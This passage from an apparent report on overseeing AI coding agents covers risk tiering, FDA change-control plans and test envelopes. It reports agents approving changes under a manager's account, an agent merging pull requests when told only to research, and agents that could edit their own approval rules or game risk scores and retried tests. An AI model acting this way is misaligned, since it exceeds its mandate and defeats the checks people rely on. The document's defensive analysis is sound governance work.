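Reviewing all 71 changes at ten minutes each would have taken one person about 12 hours over two weeks. The team could probably have managed that, so the number of changes does not explain why Manji delegated the approvals. Agents made delegation easy even though the volume did not yet require it. A company with thousands of changes a day has a much stronger reason to delegate approvals.

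The study covers one startup with three engineers, and its enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. The transcripts contain confidential material, so outsiders can't inspect them. Manji had little reason to exaggerate findings that reflect badly on the company, but a single case can't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

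### When the engineers' reviews mattered

Manji asked the two engineers how they reviewed changes. The first usually read a good part of a change but not every line. This engineer had agents read the change, run the tests and draft a review, then checked their findings and decided whether to post the review. When asked to rate from one to five whether they had read and understood every changed line, the first engineer answered three and the second answered four.

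Both engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code. The engineer with the review agents found a test that had passed in the automated check, "green by luck", but failed in three of five runs on a local computer. The team fixed it before merging. The other engineer gave the example of trying boundary values, which for the bank's lending rule would include an applicant who scores exactly 660. This engineer found that just reading the changed lines, "like a model would", added little.

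These accounts come from only two people, and Manji is their manager. But they suggest that the useful part of a review is often an experiment, and GitHub's approval record doesn't show whether the reviewer ran one. A person who only checks an agent's findings may also miss whatever the agent missed.

The approval record can also fail to show what the reviewer decided. The engineer with the review agents approved two changes on condition of a fix for a figure that would otherwise wrongly pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged the changes although the condition had not been met. Manji concludes that a reviewer should formally request changes instead of writing a condition into an approval.

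### Separating the decider from the account

A company can give each agent its own account without adding any human work per change. GitHub would then show that an agent had submitted the 71 approvals, but they would still count because a GitHub account that has permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. A script could easily rerun Manji's test on every new merge, but agent approvals would pass that test too, since it only requires the approver's account to be different from the author's.

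The company has to change the rule that counts approvals to stop agents' approvals from counting. Manji suggests requiring approval from a named owner of the code and listing only people as owners. Agents could still comment on changes and merge them once a person had approved. Only people should be able to alter the rule, because Bashi AI's agents could suspend it with the same account they used to approve changes. Written instructions are a weak substitute. An agent that Manji's team had told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of the team's 45 standing corrections to agents, 35 existed only as text.

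This rule only has to be set up once, but following it takes human time for every change. If a person has already decided and an agent passes the decision on, that person can submit the approval personally in a few seconds. If the agent has been deciding, a person now has to review the change. At Anthropic's volume, about 31 full-time staff could approve every merge at 30 seconds each, but they would have almost no time to review the changes recorded under their names.

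The rule also fails if an agent can use a person's login. An agent running on an engineer's computer may be able to approve changes as that engineer, so the approval has to come from an account that no agent can access.

A record of who decided would distinguish Manji's own decisions from those left to a session. Software can automatically record which session submitted an approval, but a person has to confirm whose decision it was, which takes a little time for each change. The person has to do this through a channel the agent cannot use, because a record the agent can write itself is not independent evidence. Approving from a protected account already meets this requirement. The company should also define what an approval means, such as having read every line or having checked an agent's findings.

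Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record that links each change to the agent sessions behind it. The record must list an accountable owner, but listing human reviewers is optional. Software could fill in the owner without any human work per change, but the owner answers for the change and may not have made any decision about it. In the worked example, the same person is both owner and reviewer, so a complete record doesn't guarantee separation of duties. The signature makes later tampering detectable, but it can't show that the original entries were true. Kainan and Hershman don't report any use of the design in practice.

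A company could also let agents approve some changes and record the agents as the approvers. Since September 2026, GitHub has allowed its own AI reviewer to give approvals that count. Agent approval takes no human time per change. It may also be easier to defend than naming a manager who may never have made the decision, since neither CC8.1 nor Article 17 expressly requires a person to approve changes. Auditors and supervisors might still reject it, particularly if the company has told customers that people review its code.

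Three days after the study period ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account. Manji plans to give the agents their own identity before the audit, but would keep a person responsible for each decision. Manji also plans to tell the auditor about the approvals the agents submitted.

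## Sorting changes by risk

A firm can save its reviewers' time by sorting changes into tiers by risk and matching the amount of review to the tier. IT service management, the discipline behind most change procedures, has long sorted changes into standard, normal and emergency. Standard changes, such as renewing a website's security certificate, save the most time because the firm authorises them in advance. If a firm makes 140 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, authorising 100 of them in advance cuts the daily review time from about 23 hours to less than seven. Emergency changes save little time because much of the checking still has to happen afterwards.

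The FCA's figures for 2019 give a rough idea of how well firms sorted changes by risk before AI agents began making them. Major changes made up about 8% of the total and led to about 19% of the incidents, so about four out of five incidents came from changes in the lighter classes. Extra scrutiny may have prevented some failures among the major changes, in which case firms sorted their changes better than these figures indicate.

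Newer schemes also use tiers. Anthropic's Claude Code team relies on "risk-based human approval", according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, sets different notice requirements for different categories of change.

### Kang's decision rule

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a rule for sorting agents' work in regulated firms. Kang works at DoiT International, a cloud services company. The rule rates each task on four dimensions:

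- Regulatory impact is strategic if a regulator requires human oversight of the function concerned, and non-strategic otherwise. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI, which Kang uses as the main model, counts the approval of credit, new accounts and transfers as strategic.
- Customer proximity is direct, indirect or internal.
- Reversibility is full, partial or irreversible, depending on whether the firm can undo the change without harming customers.
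- Data sensitivity is personal, business or public.

Software takes these ratings from a registry of regulated functions and a map of code dependencies. It then applies a series of tests and stops at the first one the task meets.

| Order | Test | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task affects a strategic function | Strict |
| 2 | It affects customers directly | Medium |
| 3 | It affects customers indirectly and involves personal data | Medium |
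| 4 | It affects customers indirectly and is irreversible | Medium |
| 5 | Confidence in the ratings is below a set threshold | Strict |
| 6 | The code is one link away from a strategic function | Strict |
| 7 | A longer chain of links connects it to a strategic function | Medium |
| 8 | None of the above | Automatic |

In the strict tier, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and later authorises the release. In the medium tier, the agent writes and tests the change alone, and a person approves the release. Changes in the automatic tier go live once they pass their tests, and people step in only if monitoring finds something unusual. Raising the bank's lending threshold from 640 to 660 meets the first test, so it is strict. A new date filter in the bank's mobile app would be medium, and a repair to an internal build tool would be automatic.

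Kang intends uncertain cases to go to the strict tier, but the order of the tests partly prevents this. Suppose an agent is asked to change the eligibility checker on the bank's website, and the software can't tell whether the checker counts as part of credit approval. The task affects customers directly, so it becomes medium before the software reaches the test for uncertainty. An internal tool with the same uncertainty would be strict. This contradicts Kang's claim that a higher risk rating never leads to a lighter tier. The firm could fix this by moving the tests for uncertainty and direct links up to second and third place, though more tasks would then be strict. The bottom of the table also has a gap, because an internal change can be irreversible and involve personal data and still end up in the automatic tier, which Kang says is for work with low impact on every dimension.

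Work can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive deployments without anomalies, if reviewers have rejected less than 5% of it and the compliance department agrees. It moves back up immediately after an anomaly, a security incident, a change in regulation, a widening of its scope or a new link to a strategic function.

Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence that a type of change is low-risk. If one in twenty deployments of that type causes an incident, there is still a 36% chance of 20 in a row without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the incident rate is below 1% takes about 300 deployments in a row without an incident. Agents could also complete 20 deployments in an hour, before a slow fault such as a wrong monthly statement had time to appear. Requiring a minimum period as well would help catch such faults.

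Kang estimates that the framework preserves 84% to 97% of the speed of agents working without oversight, with a central estimate of 91%. Kang acknowledges that these figures come from assumed inputs, not from a deployment. For the central estimate, Kang assumes that 70% of changes are automatic and keep 98% of their speed, 20% are medium and keep 85%, and 10% are strict and keep 55%. The calculation doesn't include the number of changes or reviewers, so the result is 91% whether a firm makes 100 changes a day or 30,000.

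Other plausible inputs give a very different answer. In Kang's fictional walkthrough, an internal change takes about eight minutes, a mobile app change about 45 minutes and a loan threshold change about four hours. All three are small edits, and if each would take eight minutes without oversight, the average change under Kang's central shares would take about 39 minutes, making changes roughly a fifth as fast as they would be without oversight. Agents can do other work while a change waits, so their output would fall by less than that, but only if reviewers keep up.

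### How much work tiering removes

At 30,000 changes a day, Kang's central shares give 3,000 strict changes, 6,000 medium ones and 21,000 automatic ones. Each strict change needs two human decisions and each medium change needs one, for a total of 12,000 decisions a day. At ten minutes per decision, this would take 250 full-time reviewers, compared with 625 to review every change once.

Tiering therefore divides the load by 2.5 at any volume, as long as the share of changes in each tier stays the same. If volume grew at the pace of Anthropic's merges between May and September, which rose sevenfold even on the more cautious estimate, it would cancel the whole reduction in about eight weeks. At 300,000 changes a day, people would have to make 120,000 decisions a day. To stay at 12,000, the firm would have to cut the strict share to 1% and the medium share to 2%, leaving 97% of changes automatic.

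The share of changes that need review might shrink even if the rules stay the same. A bank doesn't revise its lending criteria ten times as often because its agents write code faster. If the extra changes mostly remove unused code or add tests, the number that need strict review may hardly grow. But at Honeycomb, where incidents rose in step with merges, the extra changes seem to have been about as risky as the earlier ones. A firm in that position can review a smaller share only by letting a larger number of dangerous changes skip review or by getting better at identifying which changes are dangerous.

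### Dangerous changes in the automatic tier

Suppose 300 of the 30,000 daily changes are dangerous. If the classifier wrongly puts 5% of them in the automatic tier, 15 a day go live without human review, or nearly 4,000 in a working year, though automated tests may stop some of these. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes "fast lanes" for low-risk changes, calls false risk classification a potentially critical drawback and suggests that teams continuously monitor how their system routes changes.

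Tiering can still be safer than reviewing everything, because overloaded reviewers also miss dangerous changes. If they catch 80% of the 300 dangerous changes, they miss 60. If tiering sends them only 285 of these and gives them enough time to catch 90%, they miss about 29, and the 15 they never see bring the total to about 44. These catch rates are made up. The actual outcome depends on how accurate the classifier is and how much better people review when they have fewer changes.

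Meta has published the most data on how accurately changes can be sorted by risk. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change is to cause a serious incident, and the company first used such scores to decide which changes to hold back during busy periods such as Black Friday. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained several versions on changes from 2022 and early 2023, then tested them on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. One version was a regression, a statistical formula combining about a dozen facts such as the number of files changed, earlier incidents in those files and the author's experience. The best version was a language model that Meta had trained on its own past changes and then on examples of harmful and harmless ones.

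In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (2025), Mockus, Abreu and colleagues compared a similar regression with Meta's older method, in which experts listed the folders they considered risky. In *DRS-OSS* (2025), Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus built an open-source scorer and tested it outside Meta, on public Apache Software Foundation projects. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), Kurup, Vyas and colleagues tested a classifier on 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents.

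| Study | Classifier | Changes flagged | Harmful changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockus and colleagues | Experts' list of folders | 27.3% | 38% |
| Mockus and colleagues | Regression | 27.3% | 60.8% |
| Abreu and colleagues | Regression | 5% / 10% / 50% | 18.7% / 27.9% / 84.6% |
| Abreu and colleagues | Trained language model | 5% / 10% / 50% | 26.2% / 42.3% / 88.5% |
| Sayedsalehi and colleagues | Trained language model | 30% | 86.4% |
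| Kurup and colleagues | Decision trees | about 4% | 78.8% |

All of these classifiers missed more than 5% of the harmful changes. Meta's best model missed 11.5% even when it flagged half of all changes. In the example with 300 dangerous changes a day, that would mean 15,000 reviews and about 35 unreviewed dangerous changes. Under Kang's central shares, 30% of changes go to a person. If a firm picked that 30% with the open-source scorer, about 41 dangerous changes a day would escape review. Reviewers who caught 90% of the dangerous changes they saw would miss another 26, for a total of 67, slightly more than the 60 that got past overloaded reviewers who looked at everything.

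The Prime Video result looks far better, but it probably overstates how well the classifier would do in use. The sample has only 149 harmful changes, and the researchers kept only those they could confidently link to an incident. They also tested by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. Meta tested on later changes, which is closer to real use because a deployed classifier judges changes newer than its training data.

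Kurup and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models whether a change was risky. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught almost as many harmful changes as the decision trees, but only about 16% of the changes it flagged were harmful, compared with 93% for the trees. Newer models may well do better. At Prime Video, the number of lines changed predicted risk poorly and the complexity of the code predicted it better, so treating every small change as safe would be a bad way to define a tier.

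In these studies, catching a harmful change only means flagging it. When Meta's language model flagged 5% of changes, about one in 113 of the flagged changes had caused an incident. A reviewer who reads a hundred harmless changes to find a harmful one may well start to skim.

Meta has some evidence that flagging helps. During its winter 2023 freeze, it held back only 16% of changes, and engineers could still release some of those by giving a reason. Mockus and colleagues report that 42% more changes went in than during the previous winter and incidents fell by 52%, though other things may also have changed between the two years. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Half of them got an additional reviewer and a warning that the engineer could bypass. In that group,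 engineers abandoned 13% more changes, and nearly 10% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, while the time from submission to merge rose by less than half a percent. The trial did not measure incidents.

### An automatic tier at Meta

By 2026 Meta was using the score to decide which changes could skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RADAR, that had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR reached 25,000 reviews a day, close to Anthropic's volume of merges.

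RADAR's risk limit depends on the source of the change. Changes by human authors qualify only if their risk scores are among the safest 5%. The limit is the safest 20% for most automated sources and the safest 50% for agent tasks with a good record. To be eligible, a type of agent task needs 60 days without an incident, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. This is a much stricter test than Kang's 20 clean deployments. Each type also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which limits the damage if a task with a good record goes wrong. An AI reviewer then has to accept the change. Changes to code that falls under Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law on financial reporting, never qualify.

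Changes that went through RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. This is good evidence that Meta can pick out a large group of safe changes, but not that automated review works as well as human review, since RADAR selects changes that would rarely have caused trouble anyway. To compare the two, Meta would have to send a random sample of qualifying changes to human reviewers, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that it did not assign changes at random. Meta also relaxed one limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. The paper reports no loss of safety but doesn't give separate incident rates for before and after.

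### Who writes the rules

Meta's experts were not very good at predicting which code would cause incidents. The folders they chose covered 27.3% of all changes but only 38% of the harmful ones. This seems to favour using a trained model, although Meta's models were trained on incidents, mostly outages and similar failures, and a regulated firm has other harms to consider as well. Raising a bank's lending threshold, for example, is unlikely to crash anything but could unlawfully exclude a group of applicants. If the bank keeps the threshold as a setting outside the code, a model that scores code changes won't cover it. Meta (2025) describes configuration changes as another large source of incidents and says it is building separate models for them.

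The people responsible for the bank's legal duties therefore need to list the functions whose changes always get strict treatment. A trained model can move other changes into a stricter tier, but it shouldn't be able to exempt changes to the listed functions. A bank under DORA would also have to persuade its supervisor that software can give the independent approval that changes in the automatic tier still need.

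It also matters who sets the thresholds. Each organisation within Meta chooses its own. One relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that the risk score effectively stopped filtering them, leaving the decision to the AI reviewer. A team under pressure to deliver has a reason to do the same. Kang's requirement that the compliance department approve any move to a lighter tier guards against this.

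The rules need protection from the agents they govern. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's code review service takes its instructions from the merged version of a file in the repository, so a pull request can't change the instructions that apply to it. This protection fails if an agent can first merge a change to the file. Under Kang's tests, an edit to the registry of regulated functions could easily count as internal, reversible and free of personal data, and would then be automatic. A firm should therefore list the registry, the thresholds and the classifier as strategic functions. The need is greater with products such as Claude Ship, where the policy may be the only thing a person decides. Its agents review, fix and approve pull requests under policies that the team sets, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026).

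An agent that classifies its own changes has a conflict of interest if its task is to get them merged. Having a separate classifier assign the label doesn't fully solve this, because the agent still writes what the classifier reads. Meta's language model bases its score on a change's title, test plan and code, all of which come from the author. In the trial by Paraspatki and colleagues, authors often reworked a flagged change until its score fell below the threshold. A person usually does this by making the change safer. An agent can try fifty versions in a few minutes and may find one that scores lower but is just as dangerous. It could also split a change that requires strict review into many small ones that each look harmless.

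A firm can limit this by keeping a change in the strictest tier that any of its versions has received, unless a person moves it down. Agents should still be able to move their own changes up. An agent that has traced how the lending threshold feeds into the rejection letters may know about a risk that neither the registry nor the score reflects.

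## Limits agreed in advance

A firm can approve a set of limits and tests once, then let any change that stays within the limits and passes the tests go ahead without a new approval. Standard changes are a simple version of this arrangement. Medical device regulators have a more detailed version for changes that could harm patients.

### The FDA's plans for AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to authorise significant changes to medical devices in advance, so the maker of a device containing an AI model could need a new application each time it retrains the model. Since December 2022, the law has given makers the option of including a predetermined change control plan in an application. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further application.

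The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on plans for AI devices. It replaced the guidance of the same title (2024), and the FDA asks for the same three parts in a plan.

The first part describes the planned changes. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker should say how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will deploy the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA names three suitable types of change: better performance from retraining on new data, new sources of input such as another camera model, and certain changes in use, such as tailoring the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use.

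The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, and it fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. If a change misses the criteria, the maker records the failure and doesn't implement the change. The maker may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

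The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, including the risk of unintended bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol deal with those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the maker implements all of them.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer of them. Its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may fall below the original's by no more than a margin set in advance. If tests confirm that the new version meets both requirements, the maker updates the labelling, tells users, documents the change and releases it.

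An official explained in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the 2024 guidance covers generative AI but makes no specific recommendations for it. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI.

### Changes outside the plan

For each change, a maker has to check whether the plan describes it and whether the maker followed the protocol in making it. If the plan doesn't describe the change, the maker applies the ordinary rules to determine whether it needs a new application. If the plan describes the change but the maker departed from the protocol, the change will probably need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current version of the guidance also explains when a change still requires an application.

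In another FDA example, a company makes software that recommends ventilator settings. It retrains its model as planned but has to establish the right answers for the test cases by a different method from the one in the protocol. The company needs a new application even though the plan described the change. Selling a device that departs from its plan can be illegal, and the FDA may seek a seizure or an injunction.

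Improvements can fall outside a plan too. Suppose the retrained patient monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't add prediction to the device's approved uses without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Changing the plan itself usually requires an application as well.

### How many devices have plans

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Radiology accounted for 15 of the 28, neurology for four and anaesthesiology for three. The FDA didn't publish its final guidance on these plans until that December, so the share may have grown since.

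Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, is an example of what a plan can cover in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve's diagnostic model. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers tested it on a locked dataset from patients who were not in the training data. They also checked that its performance in subgroups of patients was not worse than the previous version's by more than a set margin.

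### Medicines and nuclear plants

The international guideline ICH Q12 (2019) describes two related tools that drug regulators use. Established conditions are the details of a medicine and its manufacture that are legally binding because they are necessary to assure quality. A company that changes one must notify the regulator or get its approval, depending on the risk, but it can change other details under its own quality system. The second tool is a protocol for a planned change, which the FDA calls a comparability protocol. The regulator first approves the studies and acceptance criteria. The company then carries out the studies. If the results meet the criteria, it reports the change, often under a lighter procedure than it would otherwise need.

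The US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 doesn't list permitted changes at all. In the form that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1999, an operator may change a plant from its description in the safety analysis report without prior approval, provided that the plant's technical specifications stay the same and none of eight criteria applies. The operator needs approval if the change would:

- increase, more than minimally, the frequency of an accident that the report already evaluates
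- increase, more than minimally, the likelihood of a malfunction of safety-related equipment that the report already evaluates
- increase the consequences of such an accident more than minimally
- increase the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally
- make a new type of accident possible
- make a malfunction with a new kind of result possible
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
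- depart from a method of evaluation on which the safety analysis relies

The operator keeps a written evaluation of each change and sends the Commission a summary at least every two years.

The nuclear rule allows unforeseen changes, but an engineer has to judge each time whether an increase is more than minimal. An FDA plan requires less judgement for each change because it sets measurable criteria, but it covers only the changes it describes. Limits for coding agents would also have to allow unforeseen changes, and would have to rely on tests that a machine can run.

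### The cost per change

An envelope suits a high volume because one review covers many changes:

cost per change = R/N + t

Suppose that writing and approving the envelope of agreed limits takes 400 hours of people's time. Reviewing 2,400 changes individually at ten minutes each would take just as long, so the envelope saves time once the firm makes more than 2,400 changes under it. Over 100,000 changes, the 400 hours come to about 14 seconds per change, and nearly all the remaining expense is the computer time for testing.

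Failed candidates also have to be tested, so if a quarter of candidates pass, the firm needs an average of four test runs per accepted change. It has to spend part of R again whenever it revises the envelope.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, also expects a plan to add work at first and save work later. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) warns that including a plan makes an application slower to prepare and harder to review, which can delay a device's launch. A maker can avoid that delay by submitting the plan with its first change instead. A firm with coding agents could likewise wait until a system receives enough agent-made changes to justify the initial work.

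### Properties instead of a list of changes

Coding agents often make changes that nobody could have listed beforehand. For example, nobody at Anthropic knew in advance which 800 API fixes Claude would ship, but the engineer directing it could have said what the fixes must not alter, such as the responses to valid requests or the rules on who may see a customer's data.

Device regulators have the same difficulty with AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as one if the provider determined and documented the change at the first assessment. A proposed reform of EU device law would add plans like the FDA's. But *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that such plans cover only changes that a maker can anticipate when it applies, and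 makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate them.

An envelope for agents therefore has to state the properties that the system must keep. One of the FDA's examples partly does this. In it, a maker may speed up software that highlights possible cancers, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. Retraining makes image processing 20% faster, and the new version meets the criteria. But the plan still specifies retraining as the method, so the maker couldn't use the plan for an unrelated change, even one that preserved the same properties.

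Regulators may not accept a plan that lists only properties. The FDA's draft guidance for all devices calls for "only a few, specific modifications", as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding. Australia's draft guidance excludes vaguely described improvements, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. A bank has more freedom because it approves its own changes, but its supervisor would have to accept that approving the envelope counts as approving every change within it.

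Stating properties also leaves a gap if the firm forgets one. If the envelope protects lending decisions but not the letters to rejected applicants, an agent could delete the reasons from the letters and still pass every test. The firm can reduce this risk by sending any difference in the system's output to a person unless the envelope expressly allows it. The nuclear criteria on new types of accident and malfunction serve a similar purpose. Reviewers will, however, spend time on many harmless differences, such as new wording on a help page, until the firm adds them to the envelope.

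*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) treats the accuracy that the AI Act requires a provider to declare as a property of the training recipe, because one version of a retrained model doesn't describe the next. It notes that neither the AI Act nor the FDA's plans explicitly require a claim about how often the recipe fails. A firm that approves an envelope for agents needs that failure rate, because it is accepting versions that don't exist yet.

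### Many attempts at the same test

Acceptance tests that work well for a few changes let through many bad ones when agents submit thousands. Suppose a test passes 5% of bad changes by chance. A company that tests one bad change a year would accept one every 20 years on average. If agents submitted 1,000 bad changes, about 50 would pass.

The share of accepted changes that are bad depends on how many good ones the agents submit. If they submit 9,000 good changes and 90% of them pass, the 50 bad changes that also pass make up 0.6% of the total. If they submit only 100 good changes and the same percentage pass, more than a third of the accepted changes are bad. A test that is adequate for a careful agent can therefore be useless for one that mostly guesses.

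Repeated attempts at one task are also a problem, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes by luck is 1 − 0.95^k.

| Attempts at a bad change | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 50 | 92% |

Rerunning an unreliable test has the same effect. If the unreliable test at Bashi AI fails 60% of the time, as the engineer's five runs suggest, an agent allowed to run it up to three times will get a pass in 78% of cases.

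Attempts at the same task often share faults, so the chance rises more slowly than in the table. But an agent that sees its results can do better than luck by keeping whatever improves the score. Suppose a bank's fraud detector is right 90% of the time, and a new version must score at least 92% on 1,000 test cases. A version that is no better than the old one has just under a 2% chance of reaching 92%. If agents produce 100 such versions with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is more than 80%. The bank would then install that version as an improvement, although it would still be right only 90% of the time.

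Ordinary software tests have a similar weakness, even when they always give the same result for the same code. An agent that keeps editing until the tests pass may produce code that works on the tested inputs and fails on others. In an appendix to the 2024 guidance, the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will prevent bias from what they learn about the data and the results, but it doesn't prescribe a method.

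### Remedies and their costs

A firm can let agents develop changes against one set of test data and check the finished candidates against another set that the agents have never seen. If each test independently passes 5% of bad changes, 0.25% pass both, so 1,000 bad candidates produce two or three acceptances instead of 50. The second test also rejects some good changes. If each test passes 90% of them, 81% pass both.

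Collecting the new data can take years, for example when a hospital needs enough cases of a rare disease or a bank has to find out whether borrowers repay. The second set also loses its value if agents see detailed results and try again. The firm then has to replace it, or at least reveal only whether a candidate passed and limit how often agents can test candidates.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that medical device makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update made under an authorised plan and selected by an AI judge. It notes that the FDA's guidance on these plans requires separate test data but sets no thresholds for validating the judges themselves.

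Stricter thresholds reduce lucky passes without requiring a second set of data. To keep the chance of accepting any of 1,000 bad changes below 5%, each bad change can have only a 0.005% chance of passing. With the same number of test cases, a typical statistical test that used to pass 90% of good changes would then pass only about 17%. The firm would need about three times as many cases to keep the 90% rate. It could instead choose a less demanding goal, such as accepting an average of one bad change a month. Stricter thresholds help less once agents have fitted their changes to the test, because the agents can keep adjusting until they reach the new threshold.

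The firm also can't set a threshold for 1,000 candidates if it doesn't know how many will come. It could allow a 2.5% chance of a bad acceptance in the first year and halve that chance each year, which keeps the total below 5% but makes the tests stricter every year. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which an AI system judges one study after another while its decision procedure keeps changing. The system can take the action the evidence is supposed to justify, decline it, or defer to a human expert. An envelope could also send borderline results to a person instead of letting the agent try again.

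A cap on attempts is the simplest remedy. In the table, stopping after three attempts instead of 50 reduces the chance of a lucky pass from 92% to 14%. The firm loses some good changes that would have passed on the fourth attempt, or has to give them to reviewers. It should count attempts by the part of the system they affect, because an agent could otherwise reset the count by opening a new task. It also has to record failed attempts, as makers do under an FDA plan, or nobody can tell how many came before a pass.

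### An envelope for a lending system

Suppose the bank has raised its lending threshold to 660, and agents now maintain the software that decides loan applications. The bank's risk, legal and engineering staff approve an envelope that allows any change with these properties:

| Property | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lending decisions stay the same | The old and new versions process the same 30,000 applications | No differences |
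| The threshold still works | Invented applications score 659, 660 and 661 but meet every other condition | Only 659 fails |
| Letters and records stay the same | The bank compares the output for the same applications | No differences |
| The system stays fast | Both versions process a heavy load | At most 5% slower than when the bank approved the envelope |
| Access to data stays the same | The bank logs which data and outside systems the software uses | Nothing new |
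| The rules stay the same | A script lists the files and settings that the agent changed | No edits to the threshold, the envelope or its tests |

Agents get three attempts per task. The bank receives 10,000 applications a day and tests each change on those received in the three days after the agent submits it, so the agent can't have fitted the change to them. The new version processes each application without affecting the real decision. Fresh data is easy to get because the bank only checks that the two versions agree and doesn't need to know whether the borrower repays. The main drawback is the three-day delay, which also holds up any later work that builds on the change. Security fixes would need a faster route with human approval.

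Three days of applications are enough to catch common faults but not rare ones. A fault that alters one decision in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missed in one day's applications and a 5% chance in three days'. If agents submitted 1,000 changes, each with such a fault, about 50 would still pass. Testing on six days of applications would reduce this to two or three. A fault that affects one application in 100,000 has a 74% chance of being missed in three days' applications, so the bank should also invent applications for unusual cases, such as joint borrowers who live abroad. For some properties, it may be able to use formal proof instead of examples.

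Suppose an agent at a bank rewrites a slow database query. The new version passes every test, and the bank releases it without anyone reading the code. The bank can release the change gradually because both versions lead to the same lending decisions. The record of the change lists the version of the agreed limits, the people who approved them, the test results and any failed attempts.

Another agent discovers that the software rounds a joint score of 659.5 up to 660, contrary to the bank's rules. It corrects the error, and 12 of the 30,000 decisions change. The correction is right but falls outside the envelope, so a person has to approve it. If an agent tries to raise the threshold to 680, the last test in the table blocks the change immediately.

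If agents make 40 changes a day to this system and 30 stay within the envelope, the bank saves five hours of review a day. If the envelope took 400 hours to write and approve, the bank would recover that time in 80 working days, or more if it often has to revise the envelope. Each change passes its tests separately, so the bank also needs to check the combined effect of the changes it has accepted.

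## Notice and process inspection instead of prior approval

Some regulators have stopped approving changes one at a time. Instead, they ask firms to report significant changes and inspect how the firms make them. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US federal agencies, is making this switch now. US stock exchanges and many carmakers already work under similar arrangements.

After the switch, a firm no longer waits for the government to approve a change, but it still waits for its own reviewers. A cloud provider still has to name the approver of each change it reports to FedRAMP, and a bank under DORA would still need an independent approval of every change. A firm therefore gains most if it used to wait longer for the government than for its own staff.

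### FedRAMP's old change requests

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the old process, in which a government official had to agree to most significant changes twice. A change is significant if it is likely to have a real effect on a system's security or privacy.

The provider first met the official who had accepted the service's risks on behalf of an agency, and presented an analysis of how the change would affect security. If they agreed that the change was routine, the provider could go ahead. Otherwise it wrote a formal request and hired an independent assessor, who planned the security tests. The official had to approve both the request and the test plan before the provider could make the change. The assessor then tested the result, and the official decided whether to accept it. If the official refused, the provider had to reduce the risks or go back to the previous version.

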